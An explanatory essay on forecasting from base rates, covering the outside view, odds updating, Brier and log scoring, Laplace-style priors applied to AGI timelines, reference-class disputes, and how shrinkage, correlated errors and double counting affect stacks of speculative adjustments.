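# Adjusting a base rate many times over: the effect on accuracy in long-run technology forecasts

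## Base rates, adjustments and how forecasts are scored

To forecast from a base rate, a forecaster finds how often an event happened in similar past cases, uses that frequency as a starting probability, and adjusts it for whatever is special about the case at hand. Psychologists set out the reasons for working in this order in the 1970s, and experienced forecasters now give it as standard advice. People also use this method for technologies that may be decades away, including advanced AI. Those forecasts tend to involve many adjustments, such as a bit up for heavy investment, a bit down for regulation, and down again for an unsolved technical problem, and most of the amounts are guesses. Forecasters disagree about whether making many such adjustments brings the final probability closer to the truth or takes it further away.

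### A family and its pet

*Superforecasting* (2015), by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, describes the best performers in a forecasting tournament that Tetlock ran. The book illustrates the forecasters' method by asking whether an invented family, the Renzettis, owns a pet. As Actuarial Review's *Are Actuaries Superforecasting Material?* retells it, the family lives in a small house and includes Frank, a bookkeeper, Mary, and Tommy, who is four. Tetlock's best forecasters would start by looking up what share of American households own a pet, which is about 62% in the passage that the economist Bryan Caplan quotes on Econlib (2015). That is their forecast before they consider any details about the Renzettis.

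Even this number varies by source. dvm360's *AVMA marks National Pet Week* (2026) gives a veterinary association's figure of 58.6% of households, or 77.5 million, in 2025. Petfood Industry's *Graph* reports a trade association's survey that found 94 million for the same year, which would be about 71% of the same total number of households.

For some details about the Renzettis, a survey gives the size of the adjustment. Pew Research Center's *About half of US pet owners say their pets are as much* (2023) reports, from a survey of 5,073 US adults, that 62% had a pet, compared with 71% of rural adults and 65% of married adults. If the Renzettis live in a rural area, the forecast therefore rises by nine points, and anyone can check that figure. The forecaster has no such figure for Frank's job or the small house. They may subtract five points because a small house has little room for a dog,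 and add three because small children beg for one. Both reasons sound plausible, but the sizes of the adjustments are guesses.

A *base rate* is how often an outcome has occurred in a set of similar past cases, called the *reference class*. Here the reference class is American households, though a forecaster could argue for American families with young children. An *adjustment* is a change to the starting forecast to account for one feature of the case. An adjustment is *speculative* when the forecaster judges its size instead of estimating it from measured past cases. Several adjustments to one starting forecast make a *stack*.

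An adjustment can be speculative even when it is based on an established fact. For example, we may be certain that Frank is a bookkeeper but only be guessing how much bookkeepers' households differ from others in keeping pets. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of practice environments for AI forecasting agents, includes an instruction to grade each piece of evidence as an established fact, a plausible inference or a guess. These grades don't cover how much the evidence should change the forecast.

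### The outside view and the inside view

The advice to start from frequencies owes most to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In *Intuitive Prediction*, a 1977 report for the US Department of Defense, they distinguished "singular" information from "distributional" information; a published version followed in 1979. For a publisher considering a new novel, the author, style and plot are singular information, and how novels sell in general is distributional. Kahneman and Tversky wrote that people rely on singular information even when it is scanty and unreliable, and give distributional information too little weight.

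A building is finished on time only if no delivery is late, no workers strike and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be large. If ten independent mishaps each have a 5% chance of happening, the chance of finishing on time is only about 60%. A planner who works through the parts of the project takes what Kahneman and Tversky called an "internal approach", and usually underestimates how long it will take. Adding some slack rarely corrects this, because the padded estimate stays close to the original. Their "external approach" is to ask how long such projects usually take.

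In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) used the names that stuck for two kinds of forecast. The *outside view* is based on similar past cases, and the *inside view* on the details of the case at hand. They illustrated the difference with one of Kahneman's own mistakes, in a story reprinted in the blog post *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*. In 1976 Kahneman was on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. He had each member write down how many months a full draft would take, and the guesses ranged from 18 to 30. He then asked the team's curriculum expert to recall other teams at the same stage. The expert said that about 40% of them had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The expert also rated this team, if anything, slightly below average in resources and potential. The team quietly stopped discussing the estimates and finished about eight years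 later.

The expert's reply followed the full method of starting with a base rate and then looking for features that would justify an adjustment. He found grounds for only a small one, in the unwelcome direction. However, he drew the reference class from memory, and Kahneman later acknowledged in the McKinsey Quarterly that this informal survey fell short of scientific standards.

People have since used the term "outside view" more loosely. Ryan Beck, a professional forecaster for the prediction website Metaculus, warns in *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?* that forecasters apply it to trend lines, or even to their own hunches about how common something is. Beck also points out that a past frequency is not always a probability. If 5% of a population has red hair, a person picked at random has a 5% chance of having it. But if North Korea had tested a long-range missile in 5% of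 the past fifty years (Beck's invented number), the chance of a test next year would not necessarily be 5%, because the timing of tests depends on politics. The frequency is still a sensible place to start.

### Updating in odds

Adding and subtracting points works badly near the ends of the scale. Nobody can take five points off a 4% chance. Forecasters therefore often work in *odds*, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so that 10% becomes 1 to 9. In odds, Bayes' rule (the theorem on how evidence should change a probability) is a single multiplication. Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, built an AI forecasting system around it:

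$$\frac{P(\text{event}\mid E)}{P(\text{no event}\mid E)}=\frac{P(\text{event})}{P(\text{no event})}\times\frac{P(E\mid \text{event})}{P(E\mid \text{no event})}$$

The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of seeing the evidence $E$ if the event will happen divided by the probability of seeing it if the event won't. Suppose that 10% of new battery designs reach the market within ten years, and that a working prototype at this stage is twice as common among the designs that do as among those that don't. The base rate gives odds of 1 to 9. A prototype doubles the odds to 2 to 9, which is a probability of 2/(2+9), or about 18%. Doubling the odds nearly doubles a small probability but raises a large one much less, for example from 90% to about 95%.

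The pet survey can be put in the same form. The odds of owning a pet are 62 to 38 for all adults and 71 to 29 for rural adults, which is a factor of 1.5. The factor for married adults is 1.14. Multiplying the starting odds by both factors gives a married rural adult a 74% chance of owning a pet.

That last step is valid only if the two facts are independent among households with pets and also among households without them. If rural people are more often married than town dwellers, both among pet owners and among people without pets, then "rural" and "married" are partly the same evidence, and the 74% counts some of it twice. The error can become serious when a forecast is adjusted many times. Applying five pieces of evidence to the 10% base rate, each with a likelihood ratio of two, raises the forecast to 18%, 31%, 47%, 64% and then 78%. If all five pieces restate the same fact, the correct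 forecast is still 18%.

Many forecasters then take logarithms. The *log-odds* of a probability $p$ are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and on this scale, multiplying the odds by a likelihood ratio means adding the ratio's logarithm. A 10% chance has log-odds of −2.20. A likelihood ratio of two adds 0.69, giving −1.50, which is again 18%. Independent adjustments therefore add up, and an error in any one of them shifts the total by the same amount.

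### Scoring a forecast

A single outcome can't show whether an 18% forecast was right or wrong. Many forecasts together can show whether a forecaster is *calibrated*, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, compared forecast chances with outcomes for 85 rain forecasts at the US Weather Bureau. Rain fell 7% of the time when the forecast chance was under 20%, and only half of the time when it was 80% or more. The forecasts ranked the days in roughly the right order, but the high ones were much too high.

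Calibration is not enough by itself. A forecaster who announces the local base rate every morning will be calibrated and will never tell a wet day from a dry one. Brier proposed a score that rewards both abilities. For yes-or-no questions the *Brier score*, in its commonest modern form, is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i-y_i)^2$$

where $f_i$ is the stated probability and $y_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better: perfect foresight earns 0, a permanent 50% earns 0.25, and certainty in the wrong answer every time earns 1. Brier's own formula adds up the squared gaps for every possible outcome, for "no rain" as well as "rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives exactly double on a yes-or-no question. Comparing scores across studies without checking which version each one uses is an easy way to go wrong by a factor of two.

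Brier's worked example shows how much departing from a base rate can improve accuracy. Rain fell on three of ten occasions. Forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.42 on Brier's scale (0.21 on the modern one), where lower is better. The actual forecasts scored 0.19 (0.095 on the modern scale). However, the example includes only ten forecasts, all made by professionals.

Exaggeration does not pay under this score. If the true chance is $p$ and the forecaster says $f$, the expected score on the 0-to-1 version is

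$$p(1-p)+(f-p)^2$$

No forecaster can remove the $p(1-p)$ part of the expected squared error, which comes from luck. The rest is the squared distance between the forecast $f$ and the true chance $p$, so an adjustment helps, on average, exactly when it brings $f$ closer to $p$. If the true chance is 18%, stopping at a base rate of 10% adds 0.0064 to the expected squared error, and overshooting to 30% adds 0.0144.

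Statisticians call a score *proper* if forecasters get their best expected result by reporting the probabilities they believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives an example of an improper rule, in which the score equals the probability the forecaster gave to the actual result. On the question of whether a fair die will show a six, the honest answer of 17% scores 0.72 on average, while a false 5% scores 0.80. Metaculus uses the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, which is proper and penalizes confident mistakes far more than the first rule does. Going from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if the forecast is right and loses 2.3 if it is wrong.

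Brier scores are hard to interpret because their unit is a squared probability. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, reports scores from ForecastBench, a benchmark for AI forecasting. In early 2026, after adjusting for question difficulty, *superforecasters* (people with top records in earlier tournaments) scored 0.086 and the best language models scored 0.103. Someone would score 0.086 by giving 71% to everything that happens and 29% to everything that does not. The gap of 0.017 amounted to a little over a year of progress in language models, so differences in the second or third decimal place matter, and detecting them takes many questions.

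### Why long-run technology forecasts are the hard case

Next-day weather is close to ideal for adjusting and scoring forecasts. Kahneman and Tversky cite studies in which people gave ranges that should have contained the true value 98% of the time, but the value typically fell outside them more than a quarter of the time. Meteorologists forecasting the next day's temperature did not have this problem. Kahneman and Tversky attribute this to repetition and feedback, because the same patterns recur and forecasters soon learn what followed each time.

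A forecast about a new technology has few similar events to draw on, and for some questions there may be none. Kahneman and Tversky's examples of nearly unique problems were demand for nuclear energy in 2000 and the date of an effective cure for leukemia. They thought long-term forecasting always lacked directly relevant frequencies, because the relevant distribution is of outcomes in the distant future. They suggested widening the question. Nobody could know England's share of the world market for "personalized urban transportation systems" in 2000, but a forecaster could look at England's share at the time across many technologies and adjust for the trend.

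Feedback is slow as well. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* found only eight questions on the site with a scorable forecast made five years before the question resolved. It is harder still to split the Brier score into parts that show whether a forecaster is poorly calibrated or poor at telling cases apart. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, note that the usual methods assume repeated forecasts of one kind of event, such as rain or no rain. A list of technology questions covers many different kinds of event.

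A forecast must also be worded precisely enough to score. "An effective cure for leukemia" doesn't specify which leukemia or how effective the cure must be, and a forecast of "the end of the common cold" could be judged right or wrong on almost any evidence. To get an AI system's view of a project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* first turns the goal into a question that can be scored, which is whether the rate of colds will fall by half by 2040.

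### The two claims

One argument for adjusting a base rate is that the details of a case carry information, so a forecaster who ignores them loses accuracy. Beck gives the example of inflation after the pandemic. US inflation had passed 5% in 15 of the previous 73 years and in none of the last 30, which gives a base rate somewhere between 0 and 20%. Conditions had changed drastically, but Beck stayed too close to the base rate and failed to predict the surge in inflation.

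The other claim is that making many adjustments, when most of them are speculative, adds more error than information. Caplan comes close to this view for ordinary people, who he thinks would forecast better if they ignored the news and used only base rates. He had bet on that principle for years and could not recall losing, though he grants that a superforecaster has to use the news to adjust.

Both claims can be true of different forecasters or different questions. Kahneman and Tversky accepted a good part of each, holding that the intuitions of knowledgeable people contain much useful information but err in predictable ways. Scoring the base rate alone and the adjusted forecast on the same questions tests the claims against each other. Cao and colleagues did this for 369 short-run questions about whether some value, such as a share price, would cross a threshold. Adjusting their system's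 base probabilities improved its score from 0.0980 to 0.0938. For the share-price questions, an AI judge found that 73% of the adjustments were in the right direction and 66% were about the right size. Of the rest, many more were too large than too small. The system also had to merge or drop any adjustment that shared a cause with another. When the researchers removed that check, the system's score on a set of 37 questions worsened from 0.0764 to 0.0824.

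## Choosing the starting point

Forecasters can take their starting number from the frequency of an outcome in a reference class, assume that a quantity will stay where it is (a *no-change forecast*), or assume that it will keep changing at its past rate (*trend extrapolation*). These methods can give very different answers to the same question. *Multitudinous outside views*, a 2020 essay by the superforecaster David Manheim, gives the example of forecasting Tesla's share price six months ahead. The price had risen about ninefold in a year, to $1,800. It had been between $200 and $1,000 for 90% of that year, so the past year's frequencies make even the current price look unlikely. A no-change forecast is $1,800, while six more months of the same growth would triple the price to $5,400.

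Manheim instead looks at the prices of options, contracts whose value depends on where the share price goes, because these prices reflect how large a move traders expect. He recalls that this method easily beat other superforecasters, who were building their own models from past prices. Someone who thinks share prices move at random should look up how far such prices usually move, not how high they usually are. So a forecaster needs some theory of how a thing works before choosing which past cases to use.

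A trend is a good starting point if someone can measure a technology's progress. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives the example of the number of transistors on a chip, which has grown at a fairly steady rate. But trends end, and Luke Muehlhauser's *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013) describes how the speed of single processors grew steadily for decades until 2004, when power use and heat stopped the growth. In a comment below the essay, a researcher who read the chip industry's planning reports for Muehlhauser found that they had warned of these limits well ahead, with accurate dates. Yet the reports of 2001 to 2005 still projected speeds that were far too high, and only the 2007 edition cut them sharply. The industry called its projections targets, which may excuse some of the error. Even so, its engineers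 kept publishing numbers that followed the trend when they had a good reason to adjust it.

### A technology sought since 1956

The raw frequency is no help in forecasting an invention that nobody has made yet. Davidson's subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Historians usually date the field of AI from a 1956 meeting at Dartmouth College. If each year after the meeting through 2026 counts as a failure, there have been no successes in seventy years, and the raw frequency gives a zero probability of success the next year.

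The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a way around this. Treat each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, $p$, and spread your belief over the possible values of $p$ before seeing any results. A convenient way to spread it is a Beta distribution with the density

$$f(p)=b\,(1-p)^{b-1},\qquad 0\le p\le 1$$

The average value of $p$ under this distribution is $1/(1+b)$, which is the probability of success in the first year. Laplace chose $b=1$, which makes every value of $p$ equally likely and gives a 50% chance of success in the first year. Davidson describes $b$ as the number of "virtual failures" that the forecaster pretends to have seen beforehand, along with one "virtual success".

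Each failed year multiplies the density by $(1-p)$. After $n$ failures, the distribution therefore has the same form, with $b+n$ in place of $b$. The chance of $m$ more failures in a row is the average of $(1-p)^m$:

$$\int_0^1 (b+n)(1-p)^{b+n-1}(1-p)^m\,dp=\frac{b+n}{b+n+m}$$

The chance of at least one success in those $m$ years is the remainder, $m/(b+n+m)$. With $n=70$ and $m=10$, Laplace's rule gives 10/81, or about 12%, for the next ten years. A forecaster who would have given the first year a 1 in 300 chance has $b=299$ and gets 10/379, or about 2.6%.

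| Chance in the first year | Chance in the first ten years | Chance in 2027, after 70 failures | Chance in 2027–2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 91% | 1 in 72 | 12% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 1 in 170 | 5.6% |
| 1 in 300 | 3% | 1 in 370 | 2.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 1 in 1,070 | 0.9% |

Davidson objects that Laplace's rule, applied at Dartmouth in 1956, would have given AGI a 91% chance of arriving within ten years, although ambitious research projects rarely succeed that fast. The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of trial length. One-year trials give 91%, but two-year trials give 83% and monthly trials give 99%. Davidson avoids this dependence by setting the prior from the chance of success over a fixed span, such as 10% in the first twenty years, so that shorter trials each get a smaller chance.

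How much seventy years of failure should change a forecast depends on the prior. Those years cut Laplace's yearly chance from 1 in 2 to 1 in 72, but the more cautious forecaster's only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370. Someone who already thought the task would probably take centuries learns little from seventy years without success. The 2.6% therefore comes mostly from the choice of 1 in 300. After the update, the odds from the two starting points still differ by a factor of 5.2, more than the fourfold change from two independent pieces of evidence that each double the odds.

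### Where 1 in 300 comes from

Davidson considered four reference classes. The one he finds most relevant is ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. His 11 examples took a median of 75 years to complete. The list contains only successes, so he corrects for that and arrives at a conservative figure of 1 in 300, which gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving within a century of work. His optimistic figure for the same class is 1 in 50.

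The second class is transformative technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020. Giving each a high yearly chance of success would imply an implausible number of breakthroughs per decade, so he caps the chance at about 1 in 100. The third class is past inventions that transformed work and society, which are rare enough to suggest a limit of 1 in 130. The last class is famous mathematical conjectures, which mathematicians solved at a rate of about 1 in 170 a year. This class has the best data, but he considers it the least relevant to AGI. He calls all four arguments fairly weak, combines them without a formula, and settles on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

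Besides calendar years, Davidson tried two other units of effort. He counted each 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers as a trial, and did the same for each 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system. He expected both to grow quickly, which meant many more trials in the coming years. His central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4% with calendar years, 8% with researcher-years and 15% with computing power. To combine them, he gave each method a 30% weight and gave 10% to the possibility that AGI can never exist, and he wrote that he had set these weights by intuition. After accounting for the failures so far, he reached 8% overall. Other inputs that he found plausible gave anything from 1% to 18%. If AGI hadn't arrived by 2025, his central estimate for 2036 would fall to 4.6%.

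The starting year matters less than it may seem. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, moving the start of serious effort from 1956 to 2000 raises the calendar-year figure only from 4.2% to 4.8%. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), an explanation of the model, identifies the reference classes and the upward moves from the other kinds of trial as the most important part. In a comment on the LessWrong copy, a reader objected that it makes no sense to speak of a clear-cut "first trial". Davidson answers this kind of criticism by saying that the yearly trials are a convenience. He treats the model as a way of spreading probability over the total effort that AGI might require, and argues that a different mathematical form would give similar results from similar inputs.

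The bigger limitation is that the model accounts for nobody having built AGI but not for how close anyone has come. In 2021 Davidson thought this made his near-term figures too high, since the best AI systems were far from AGI. AI has advanced so much since then that the omission now probably makes them too low. A forecaster should expect to move a long way from the starting point of 2.6%.

### Which past cases are similar

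Philosophers call the difficulty behind Davidson's choices the *reference-class problem*. The same event belongs to many classes, and its probability changes with the class. Manheim's example is how long the North Korean leader Kim Jong-un will live. A North Korean man can expect to reach 68, but Kim's brother died at 46, his father at 70 and his grandfather at 82. A political scientist might prefer the class of dictators of small nuclear states who know that Libya's Muammar Gaddafi was killed after giving up his nuclear program, but Kim is its only member.

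The philosopher Hájek argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that versions of the reference class problem arise for all the main interpretations of probability, including the one that treats it as a personal degree of belief, and not only for the one that defines it as a frequency. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can keep the problem small when a forecaster makes many predictions at once, though they can't solve it for a single case. The tools are therefore more useful for questions like who owns a pet, which a forecaster can check against thousands of households, than for predicting the arrival of one technology.

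Using some reference class can still work better than relying on the examples that come to mind. Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer studied private-equity investment decisions in *Robust analogizing and the outside view* and found that a reference class of analogous cases performed better than a few analogies familiar to the decision maker. But investors have many past deals to choose from, so the finding may not apply to long-run technology forecasts.

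### The quarrel over the term "outside view"

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argued that people should stop saying "outside view". Like Beck, he had heard them apply it to trends, and also to trusting experts, averaging several methods and dismissing an idea because it sounded like science fiction. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. He thought all of these methods were sometimes useful, but objected that people defended them with research that had tested other methods. In one of his examples, a person knows that things usually take longer than expected and doubles their estimate because doubling feels about right. Calling this speculative adjustment the outside view hides the fact that it is a guess.

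Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, replied that the people he talked to usually made clear which trend or which experts they meant. He thought the worse habit was saying "the" outside view, as if each question had only one. Muehlhauser had already recommended saying "an outside view" for the same reason. Garfinkel also feared that people who gave up rough reference classes would replace them with shaky chains of reasoning. He recalled the argument that AI had reached the intelligence of insects just as computers reached the power of insect brains, so human-level AI would follow soon after computers matched the human brain. Several thinkers had already compared AI with insects around the 1990s, so he thought people should have been more suspicious of the new comparison. Another participant answered that some of the older remarks were offhand, and Garfinkel accepted that careful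 tests of the new claim would weaken his point.

The two men agreed that anyone arguing seriously about a particular forecast has to name their method. In the same discussion, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky offered a test for whether a set of past cases counts as a reference class. If the new case differs from the past cases more than they differ from each other, the forecaster is drawing an analogy, and the good record of reference classes doesn't apply.

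### Averaging several classes

When reference classes disagree, Manheim advises consulting several. Muehlhauser recommends weighting each class by its relevance, then adjusting the combined forecast if the forecaster knows something specific about the case. Readers of Manheim's essay objected to a plain average because some classes fit much worse than others and some overlap. Manheim thought weights were better than nothing but doubted they were the main answer. He thought that on hard questions, understanding causes would help more than finding a better set of classes.

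A plain average can be badly wrong even with two starting points. Suppose a forecaster in 1956 gave equal weight to Laplace's prior and to the 1-in-300 prior. The average of their present-day figures, 12% and 2.6%, is about 7.5%. But seventy failures in a row had a 1 in 71 chance under Laplace's prior and an 81% chance under the other. By Bayes' rule, Laplace's prior should now have less than 2% of the weight, which makes the weighted average 2.8%. Davidson makes the same correction. Starting with equal weights on first-year chances of 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, he gets 9.5% for AGI by 2036 without reweighting and 5.4% with it.

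### When the classes conflict

Disagreements about AI often come from different views of what kind of thing it is. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, compare it to earlier technological revolutions. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years AI will start improving itself in a loop and overcome limits that now look firm. In *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* (2026), Manheim asks whether the right base rate comes from technological revolutions or from the emergence of a new, smarter species.

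Even the first reference class is hard to count. Suppose the question is whether a transformative technology at first harms most of the people it affects. Manheim starts with farming and industrialization and finds harm in both. He then asks ChatGPT for the five largest technological transformations, and it makes a plausible case for early harm from all five. He admits that his question was leading, and that ChatGPT left out the harms when he asked more neutrally. He also names vaccines, sanitation and infection control as revolutions that helped people from the start, which lowers the rate to five out of eight. If refrigeration, washing machines and bicycles count too, as he thinks they arguably do, the rate is five out of eleven.

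These technologies also have so little in common that almost any invention would pass Yudkowsky's test for inclusion, so the class is weak evidence about any one member. The class of new, smarter species, by contrast, has one obvious member, our own, and a single case can't show how much such cases vary. Manheim concludes that with so few cases and so many differences between them, a forecaster's views about what has changed could easily overwhelm the base rate.

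Averaging doesn't settle a conflict like this, because the two sides disagree about the weights. Suppose the technology class gives some disaster a 2% chance and the new-species class gives it 40%. Equal weights make the forecast 21%, while a one-tenth weight on the new-species class makes it about 6%. Reporting both figures and the weight is more useful than reporting the average alone, because readers can then substitute their own weight. Past data can't be used to adjust the weight, as it was for the two priors, because both sides accept the same history. But they expect different things in the next few years, so the weight should shift depending on whether a self-improvement loop appears.

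### What to write down

A forecast should state its starting point fully so that other people can check it. It should give the rule for choosing members of the reference class, including whether failures are included, since Davidson had to correct a list made up entirely of successes. The count should be a pair of numbers, such as zero successes in seventy years or five harmful technologies out of eight, because "history suggests" could describe either. With a count as small as zero, the forecast should also state the prior, here 1 in 300. Finally, it should specify both the years in the record and the years being forecast. With the same prior and zero successes in seventy years, the probability is 0.27% for 2027 alone and 2.6% for the decade.

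The forecaster should also say whether the starting number already includes a trend. Davidson's calendar-year figure of 4% leaves out the growth of spending on AI, while his 15% includes an expected rise in computing power. A forecaster who starts from 15% and adds a few points because companies are investing heavily in computing counts the same growth twice.

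## Setting the size of each adjustment and adding them up

After choosing a base rate, a forecaster must decide how far each feature of the case should move it. Small differences in these decisions compound. Suppose the base rate is 10% and the forecaster finds eight reasons to think the event is more likely than usual. If each reason doubles the odds, the forecast rises to 97%. If each multiplies the odds by 1.41, which is half as large a step in log-odds, the forecast rises to 64%. A factor of 1.2 gives 32%. Few people could say from experience whether a favorable court ruling should multiply the odds by 1.2 or by 2, yet making that choice for all eight reasons decides whether the event looks doubtful or nearly certain.

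### When one adjustment is worth making

Let τ (tau) be the typical size of a feature's true effect on the log-odds, measured as the standard deviation of the true effects across features of this kind, which raise the chance about as often as they lower it. Let σ (sigma) be the typical size of the error in the forecaster's estimate of the effect. A forecaster who ignores the feature has an expected squared error of τ². One who applies the estimate in full has an expected squared error of σ², because only the error in the estimate remains. Applying the estimate in full therefore helps only if σ is smaller than τ.

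The forecaster can also apply a fraction $w$ of the estimate, which gives an expected squared error of

$$(1-w)^2\tau^2+w^2\sigma^2$$

The left-hand term comes from the part of the true effect that the forecaster leaves out, and the right-hand term from the part of the error that gets in. The total is smallest at

$$w=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

Statisticians call this *shrinkage*. If τ = 0.5 and σ = 0.6, a typical feature multiplies or divides the odds by about 1.65, and a typical estimate is off by a factor of about 1.8. Ignoring the feature gives a mean squared error of 0.25 in the log odds, while applying the estimate in full gives 0.36, so the full adjustment makes the forecast worse. Applying 41% of the estimated change in log odds minimizes the error, reducing it to 0.15. An estimated doubling of the odds then becomes a factor of 1.33.

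Applying any fraction of the guess below 82%, which is twice the best fraction, is more accurate than ignoring the feature. So a guess too noisy to apply in full can improve a forecast if the forecaster applies a small enough fraction of it.

### Eight adjustments at once

When the errors in several estimates are independent, some push the forecast up, others push it down, and they partly cancel. One person's guesses about one technology seldom have independent errors. Someone excited about fusion power will make the upward adjustments too large and the downward ones too small, and both mistakes raise the forecast. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ (rho), the variance of the total error from applying $n$ adjustments in full is

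$$n\sigma^2\bigl(1+(n-1)\rho\bigr)$$

The table gives the typical error of the final forecast, in log-odds, for eight features with independent true effects and the same τ and σ as before.

| Method | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| All eight in full | 1.70 | 2.99 |
| Each shrunk to 41% | 1.09 | 1.48 |
| The sum shrunk to 18% | 1.20 | 1.28 |

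If the true chance is 10%, an error of 1.41 gives a forecast of 31% or 2.6%, depending on its direction, and an error of 2.99 gives 69% or 0.6%.

The correlation adds so much to the total error because it means that part of the error is the same in every adjustment. A correlation of 0.3 is equivalent to a shared error of about 0.33 in every adjustment plus a separate error of about 0.50 in each. Across eight adjustments, the separate errors partly cancel and total 1.42, while the shared error adds up in full to 2.63.

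Shrinking each adjustment to 41% of its estimated size is best when the errors are independent, but when their correlation is 0.3 it makes the forecast slightly worse than the base rate alone. The best fraction at that correlation is 18%, which lowers the error only from the base rate's 1.41 to 1.28. With adjustments shrunk to 18%, eight estimated doublings move a 10% base rate to 23%, instead of the 97% they would give without shrinking. If the errors are in fact independent, shrinking to 18% gives an error of 1.20, not much worse than the 1.09 from shrinking to 41%. When the correlation is unknown, it is therefore safer to shrink too much than too little.

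Applying every adjustment in full can reduce accuracy even when the guesses are better. With σ = 0.3, each adjustment would be well worth applying in full on its own, but applying all eight in full does more harm than good if their errors have a correlation above about 0.25. The best fraction of each adjustment to apply also falls as the number of reasons of the same quality grows. At τ = 0.5, σ = 0.6 and ρ = 0.3, it is 41% for one adjustment, 27% for four, 18% for eight and 11% for sixteen.

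### Counting the same evidence twice

Overlap between features is a separate problem from correlated errors, and it arises even if the forecaster sizes every factor perfectly. In the extreme case, several features restate one fact and should count only once. Partial overlap is more common and harder to notice.

Suppose that 80% of successful technologies and 40% of failures attract record funding at some stage, and that the same percentages see a surge in hiring. Each sign on its own doubles the odds of success, but companies with record funding usually hire. Among technologies with record funding, say 90% of the successes and 75% of the failures show a hiring surge. Once the forecaster has counted the funding, the hiring surge multiplies the odds by only 1.2 (90/75). Together the two signs multiply the odds by 2.4, which raises a 10% base rate to 21%. Doubling the odds twice would give 31%.

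Bayes' rule copes with any amount of overlap in this way, provided that the forecaster measures each new factor among cases that already share the features counted so far:

$$\frac{P(E_1,E_2\mid \text{event})}{P(E_1,E_2\mid \text{no event})}=\frac{P(E_1\mid \text{event})}{P(E_1\mid \text{no event})}\times\frac{P(E_2\mid E_1,\text{event})}{P(E_2\mid E_1,\text{no event})}$$

If a technology has eight encouraging signs, each of which would double the odds on its own, but each one after the first multiplies the odds by only 1.2, the forecast is 44%. Most forecasters have no data on how common a hiring surge is among well-funded technologies that later failed, so they have to guess the conditional factor too. They can at least ask how much they would still learn from this sign if they already knew about the others.

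### Reasons that all point one way

Shrinkage deals with random errors, but it can't correct the bias of a forecaster who looked for reasons on only one side. The psychology paper *Reasons for Confidence* proposed that people become overconfident because they rely more on reasons for their chosen answer than on reasons against it. This bias could enter while they search their memories or when they review what they found. The paper's first experiment tested whether people would be less biased if they had to write down as much relevant evidence as they could before answering general-knowledge questions with two possible answers.

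A one-sided search for adjustments can distort a forecast even when each adjustment is the right size. If a technology has eight features that double the odds and eight that halve them, the adjustments cancel and the correct forecast is the base rate, here 10%. A forecaster who finds all eight favorable features but only four of the unfavorable ones reaches 64%.

A similar bias arises when forecasters consider many features and keep the ones that seem to matter most. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler described the underlying effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Suppose someone estimates the value of three options and picks the one with the highest estimate. If all three are truly worth zero and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of one, the highest estimate is 0.85 too high on average. Each estimate is unbiased, but choosing the highest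 one favors options whose errors happened to be positive. With 30 options, the average overestimate is about two standard deviations, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

The disappointment shrinks when one option really is better than the others, though less quickly than Smith and Winkler first thought. Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction after another analyst alerted them to an error in their simulation. When the options' true values are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 in the original paper. The decision can still be a good one, as the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) explains, because the mistake is believing the chosen option's estimate.

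A stack of adjustments can suffer from the same curse. Suppose a forecaster considers 30 features that have no effect, estimates each with an error of 0.6 in log odds, and writes down the eight that seem to raise the chance most. On average, each of those eight will seem to multiply the odds by about 2.05. Applied in full, they raise a 10% base rate to 97%, as eight true doublings of the odds would.

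Smith and Winkler's remedy, which they call "disciplined skepticism", is to combine each estimate with a prior belief about how large such values usually are. The shrinkage formula does this for adjustments. If the 30 features have real effects with τ = 0.5, the eight most favorable estimates average a factor of 2.5, and the true effects behind them average 1.5. Shrinking the estimates to 41% corrects their size, but it doesn't account for the other 22 features, whose true effects on average pull the forecast down as far as the chosen eight push it up. Using only the shrunken eight would still move the forecast to about 70%, when the correct answer is, on average, the base rate. So a forecaster who keeps only the strongest reasons has to pick them by size in either direction, not by how well they support the emerging conclusion.

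### Overreacting to weak evidence

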